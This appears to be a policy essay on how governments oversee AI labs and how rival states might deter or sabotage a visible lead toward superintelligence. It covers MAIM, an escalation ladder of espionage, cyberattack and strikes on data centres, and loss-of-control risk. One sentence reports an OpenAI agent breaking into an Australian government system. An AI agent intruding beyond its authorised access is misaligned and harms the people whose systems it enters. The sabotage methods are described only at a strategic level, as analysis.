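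The Super Intelligence Force has more official weight. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence and so oversees the American intelligence agencies. Other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and control of models.

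According to Stan, Michael is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches and other incidents at AI laboratories. If companies cooperate, officials could learn more from it about unreleased models than from any record of chips or money. But the force isn't the start of a government AI project; Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says it will not operate as a research laboratory. Clayton has also rejected a pause. He said on CNBC that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

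The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that federal prosecutors should notify the task force, if asked, when they open AI investigations and before they bring charges or settle. This could help officials in Washington connect cases across different offices. It could equally let them discourage a prosecution that might hurt a leading American company, since the task force's founding memo also gives it the job of protecting American leadership in AI and supporting innovation without burdensome regulation.

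A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, which neither the accord nor the June order requires them to do. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. Ferguson's two jobs leave him investigating the companies whose lead the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to protect.

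The cryptography case is the best example of officials responding to capability alone. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing their own unreleased models when they found flaws in mathematics that secures internet traffic. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had issued advice on moving to newer methods that the findings don't affect. Officials influenced the release of a dangerous result without a legal order. But they relied on the companies to report it, and a company that saw a commercial or military use for the flaws might have kept quiet.

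None of these interventions began because an American company had bought too many chips or raised too much money. Anthropic's record stock-market listing went ahead, and builders kept working on the largest data centres. Officials acted on chips in 2026 mainly to keep them from Chinese users. They may have privately used financial or chip records to decide whom to watch, but there is no public evidence either way.

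### Chinese limits on staff and sales

China has been quicker to restrict people's travel. Early in 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, out of concern that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with a government that had just discovered the value of a small private company and wanted to keep its knowledge in the country.

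In March 2026, while Chinese officials were reviewing Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, the Financial Times reported that they had barred two of its founders from leaving China. The next month they prohibited the sale. The travel bans let Beijing put pressure on a company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore, where Chinese officials had no direct authority over its bank accounts or offices. Travel bans also protect engineers' knowledge, which a review of share sales cannot do because engineers can take what they know to a new employer without selling anything.

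China can also gain partial control of a company for much less than the price of buying it. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The stake gave officials a view of the business and some influence over it. An American president has no comparable standing arrangement with AI companies and would have to negotiate one or ask Congress for it.

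Neither government has taken full ownership of a leading developer, although the Chinese state faces fewer legal obstacles to doing so. It may see little need for ownership if it can stop a sale, keep the founders in the country and appoint a director without running the company itself.

### Carrigan's objection

Bostrom suggested that a state could promptly nationalise a project close to superintelligence. Carrigan thinks this was politically naive. He objects, in a single sentence, that Bostrom expects too much of governments and wrongly assumes that technology companies aren't already part of the national-security system.

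The American record of 2026 supports the claim about expectations. Many of the conditions Bostrom thought would lead to intervention were in place. Prominent researchers and company leaders were publicly warning about superintelligence, METR had reported faster progress inside Anthropic, and the intelligence chief was in charge of AI policy. Yet the White House asked for promises and reports. Clayton explained why when he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times. A government that fears a rival more than its own companies has a reason not to interfere with a successful project.

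This does not refute Bostrom's qualified claim, because no company had built a superintelligence and officials may have judged that none was close to doing so. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act also shows how quickly a government can turn to compulsion when it wants something from a developer. Carrigan's objection gives more reason to doubt that officials would want to take over than that they could.

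His claim about existing ties is largely right, but these ties give the government and companies influence over each other. Anthropic's models were already running on classified military networks when the dispute began, and its dependence on government work gave the Pentagon a way to punish it. Nvidia's chief executive, meanwhile, was among Trump's advisers on AI in October, according to Khaleej Times. Such relationships make nationalisation less likely, because officials can get much of what they want from a contractor and the contractor can argue against anything more.

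The Super Intelligence Force's charter also suggests that nationalisation is unlikely. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", and nationalising a developer would almost certainly require a new law.

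## How rival states respond to a visible lead

A government has no legal authority over an AI project in a rival country, so it can't demand records from the company running the project or nationalise that company. If the project gains a *visible lead*, an advantage in AI capability that other governments can observe and believe to be real, a rival government has roughly seven choices.

| Response | What it can achieve | What the state needs to know | Example |
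|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the lead | Saves the cost of competing | That the lead is temporary or tolerable | Most countries have no frontier project |
| Race | Closes the gap | Roughly how far ahead the rival is | China's investment in its own AI chips |
| Spy | Better information, or stolen methods | Who holds the secrets | Theft of Google's documents on AI chips |
| Deny inputs | Slows the rival's growth | Who supplies and uses the inputs | American chip controls |
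| Negotiate | Limits, or warnings of accidents | Enough to check what the rival promises | The US-China AI talks of 2026 |
| Sabotage | A delay, perhaps without open blame | Where the important work happens and how to reach it | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges |
| Attack | A longer delay | Where most of the rival's chips and factories are | Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 |

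Governments can combine these responses. In one week of November 2026, the United States was racing China, tightening limits on China's access to chips, and negotiating with it. The responses at the bottom of the table need much better information than those at the top. An export control can slow a whole country's AI industry even if officials don't know what any one cluster is computing, but a saboteur has to find the right cluster and a way into it.

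### When preventive action pays

*Preventive action* is sabotage, attack or coercion meant to stop a rival's lead before it becomes decisive. As a simple rule, it pays only if

p × L > C.

The state should act only if p is greater than C ÷ L. Here p is the state's estimate of the probability that the rival will gain a decisive lead if left alone, L is the loss that acting would avert, and C is the loss that acting would cause, including through retaliation.

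Suppose a state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a rival gained a decisive lead. An attack would avert half of that loss on average, because it might fail or only delay the rival, so L is 50. If C, what the state would lose by attacking, is 20, the state should attack only when it thinks a decisive lead is more than 40% likely.

Suppose the state faces 100 situations like this, and in ten of them the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Intelligence agencies warn the state in nine of those ten cases. They also warn about some innocent projects, and the result depends heavily on how many.

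| Innocent projects that trigger a warning | Chance that a warning is right | Justified attacks | Needless attacks | Net gain if the state acts on every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 9 | 4.5 | 180 |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 20% | 33% | 9 | 18 | −90 |

In the middle row, attacking after every warning is worthwhile, even though half of the attacks hit innocent projects and one real lead goes unnoticed. In the bottom row, a state that knows how often its agencies are wrong will not attack at all, so all ten real leads succeed. If the state wrongly believes it is in the middle row, it will attack 18 innocent projects. Poor information can therefore lead a state to attack innocent projects, miss real leads, or do both.

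Whether a state should act depends as much on C, the harm it would suffer by acting, as on the evidence. If covert sabotage does the state 1 unit of harm and averts 20, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival is ahead exceeds 5%. A state that started with a 10% suspicion would sabotage its rival before receiving any warning. But if an open attack on a nuclear power carried a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of harm, C would rise by 50 units, to 70. The attack could avert only 50 units, so it would not be justified even if the state were certain of the rival's lead.

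The rule leaves out at least two things that real governments would consider. A state has options besides acting and doing nothing, such as waiting for better evidence or offering a deal. The rival may also expect the attack and strike first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how states will respond to a lead is that the threat of preventive action will deter every state from seeking one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

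In this theory, rivals fear that a state might hand over all AI research to AI systems and so reach superintelligence well before anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. The leader might then be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired in retaliation. If it lost control of the superintelligence, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have grounds to stop the project whether or not they think its owner can control it.

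The second step is the threat that rivals will disable a state's project before it achieves a decisive lead, which leaves the state little reason to try. This threat depends on data centres being hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

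A rival would have several ways to act, which the paper arranges as a ladder of escalation:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, internal messages and buildings.
2. It steals model weights or secretly interferes with training, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks to delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power.
4. It physically attacks data centres or the power plants that supply them.
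5. It attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid them.

The paper predicts that this standoff will arise without a treaty but says it needs maintenance to remain stable. Both sides must understand the escalation ladder and know that the other is ready to use it, or a limited cyberattack could look like the start of a war. States must keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which the threat may not deter. They should also build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The paper compares the agreement not to fortify to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences. That treaty is a mixed precedent,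 since the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

The remaining condition is that states can tell a destabilising project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, so that rivals spare data centres that only serve consumers.

### Objections to the theory

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this last condition is the theory's weakest point, for four reasons.

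- Chips, data centres and compute are the easiest things to monitor, but new algorithms and training methods may matter just as much. American officials were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 partly for this reason.
- A breakthrough could come so quickly that a rival had no time to recognise it and respond.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
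- Spying can itself cause a crisis, particularly since a spy who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Even a state that watches its rival closely may be deceived, because a rival close to superintelligence would want to appear further behind than it was to avoid sabotage. If each side expects this, neither can be reassured by a lack of evidence. AI Frontiers describes how the fear could escalate, as each government worries that seeming close to success will provoke the other to attack, and so considers attacking first.

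MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state has to act on a forecast of what a rival's project will become. That forecast would depend mostly on the project's capability and use, which are the hardest things for outsiders to establish. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that has already happened and that the victim can hardly miss.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. Besides ordinary inspections, it proposes AI inspectors that would examine a developer's code and report only whether the developer was obeying the rules, which would protect its commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers replies that the technology might arrive too late to be useful. A better defence of the theory is that deterrence doesn't require certainty. An owner who knows that a nervous rival might overreact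 has an extra reason for restraint. But that nervousness also creates a standing risk of needless attacks like those in the table.

Other critics doubt that a state would carry out the threat. AI progress is gradual, so there may be no single event that persuades leaders to strike, and they would risk massive retaliation if they did. A state that thinks it is about to win might also be willing to absorb a lot of damage.

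Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that the victim may not notice it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But a developer that blames its failures on bad luck has received no warning and will start again. A suspicious government could also mistake ordinary failures, which large clusters suffer every day, for sabotage by a rival.

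### How long an attack would delay a rival

MAIM also assumes that an attack would accomplish something. A four-step 2026 model of physical attacks on AI compute estimates how much they would delay the United States or China.

1. It sets a target, the amount of compute needed to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. The target is in *effective* compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the chips a task needs, effective compute doubles.
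2. It projects how much compute each country will have. China starts with about 14% of the world total and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. It estimates how quickly algorithms improve, which depends partly on how much compute researchers have for experiments.
4. It removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

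The results depend more on whether the attacker stops new chips from arriving than on how many existing ones it destroys.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | At its peak, nearly ten times that delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Existing compute and factories together | A similar peak, but late attacks remain useful for longer |
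| Both, followed by 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

In the model, none of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years if carried out in the last year of development. Overall, the model suggests that a physical attack would cause a delay of between one and five years.

A single attack on data centres causes little delay because compute is growing very fast. Suppose, for example, that a country has 1 unit of compute, its stock triples each year, and an enemy destroys 90% of it. A year later the country has the surviving 0.1 units plus 2 new ones, or 2.1 units instead of 3, which puts it only about four months behind schedule.

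The attacked country can recover faster by taking chips from other users. In the model, the government can give 90% of the surviving compute to its leading developer, which then uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. Weaker attacks could leave the developer with more compute than before. If it had 20% of the country's compute and an attack destroyed half of the total, it would then have 45% of the original total, more than twice its previous amount. Nationalisation seemed unlikely in the United States in 2026, but an attack could make it much more likely.

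Several of the model's assumptions make attacks look less effective than they might be. In the model, the victim keeps building at full speed, but investors and insurers may not want to pay for data centres that an enemy is bombing. The model also has AI increasingly speeding up research, so that better algorithms make up for lost chips. If research accelerates less, an attack would cause a longer delay. Finally, the model includes only attacks on compute, not those on staff or the wider economy.

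Other considerations make attacks less attractive than the delays alone suggest. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, many with multiple buildings, in a country with nuclear weapons. It would be almost impossible for China to do this to the United States, and destroying Taiwan's chip factories would hurt China's own supply. Attacks on factories also work best early, before anyone has good evidence that an attack is necessary.

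These results change the decision rule mainly by reducing L, because an attack that only postpones a rival's success averts much less of the loss than one that prevents it. If a two-year delay were worth 15 units to the state and the attack still did the state 20 units of harm, attacking would leave it worse off even if it were sure that its rival was about to win.

### What states did up to December 2026

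By late 2026 the American lead was visible. American companies owned most of the world's large AI data centres, and METR had publicly reported that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. China did not publicly warn the United States that it would disable a project that went too far. Such a warning might have been expected if mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described relations between AI superpowers, as *Superintelligence Strategy* had claimed in 2025.

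Espionage was common, but the known cases look more like attempts to catch up than attempts to find out whether a rival had a decisive lead. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A month later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Court cases and company statements are a biased sample, since an intelligence agency that measured a rival's progress would not announce it.

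Spying also seems to have done little damage to relations between the two governments. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, but the spying allegations surrounding him did not come up at the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The United States and China each tried to deny the other inputs or kept the option to do so. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. In 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers use, and it later suspended the ban for a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has now extended the suspension by only two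 months, to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to the American military remains in force. The shorter extension lets Beijing restore the wider ban soon if talks go badly, though the article presents the extension as a sign of goodwill.

China was also racing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If Beijing had expected the United States to gain a decisive lead within a year or two, it would presumably have bought every chip it could, so the small orders suggest that it did not expect this. They could equally reflect a fear of depending on a supplier that Washington controls.

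There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged or attacked an AI project to counter a rival's lead. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The attacks showed that commercial data centres can become military targets, but they had no evident connection to progress in AI. Secret sabotage is harder to rule out, because its victims might not have recognised it.

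The most visible new response was negotiation. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) said the next round would take place in November, while *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted the White House's wording as "by November".

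An incident channel could keep a rival government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, Beijing might suspect that the intrusion was deliberate. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a cyberattack and a market crash might all count as incidents.

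On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could give each government some idea of what the other's developers consider dangerous, without showing how close any of them is to a decisive lead.

After the US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that a human must be involved in any decision to launch a major military operation. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither side has described a way to check it. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

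It is unclear whether the formal dialogue due in November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that the two governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. In a Caixin opinion article published three days before that date, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as planned for November. By early December there was no confirmed public account of a meeting on the 27th. The leaders had discussed AI in person eight days earlier, but separately from the dialogue their officials were preparing.

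The Chinese and US militaries' working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The report doesn't say that AI was on the agenda, but a working line of communication between the two militaries would matter if either side ever suspected sabotage.

This conduct fits the decision rule better than it fits MAIM. Attacking the United States would be extremely damaging for China, and Chinese leaders may not believe that any American company is close to a decisive lead. Under those conditions, the rule favors responses that are much less damaging than war, such as spying, racing and talking. The record is weaker evidence of how either government would behave if it came to believe that the other was a few months from superintelligence.

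### Whether being seen makes a project safer

A rival that knows where a project's chips are can attack them more effectively and with fewer resources, so an attack becomes worthwhile at a lower probability p. Knowing what the chips are doing may instead raise or lower p itself.

An owner with nothing to hide can gain from openness. Take the earlier case of a state that suspects a rival with 10% probability and would find covert sabotage worthwhile above 5%. Suppose it can first send inspectors, who clear 95% of innocent projects but also wrongly clear 10% of dangerous ones. After a clean inspection, the probability that the project is dangerous falls to

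0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%,

and sabotage no longer pays. An owner who really is close to a decisive lead has the opposite incentive, because an accurate inspection would confirm the rival's fears. Rivals may therefore treat a refusal as an admission, even though an innocent company could refuse in order to protect its trade secrets.

A satellite image can show a rival where to strike, but not whether a data centre serves customers or trains a dangerous model. A large commercial data centre may do both, in which case a rival could not disable the research without also cutting off the customers. With a national project, however, everyone would know its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on the grounds that satellites would easily find its desert site and China would not wait for it to succeed.

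Inspections may not protect a project from attack. International inspectors had visited Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Israel did not trust their assurances and bombed it in June 1981. Iraq started a secret enrichment programme the following year, and outsiders did not discover it until 1991. An attack on a known data centre could similarly lead its owner to move the surviving chips to smaller or underground sites under military control, where rivals would find them much harder to monitor.
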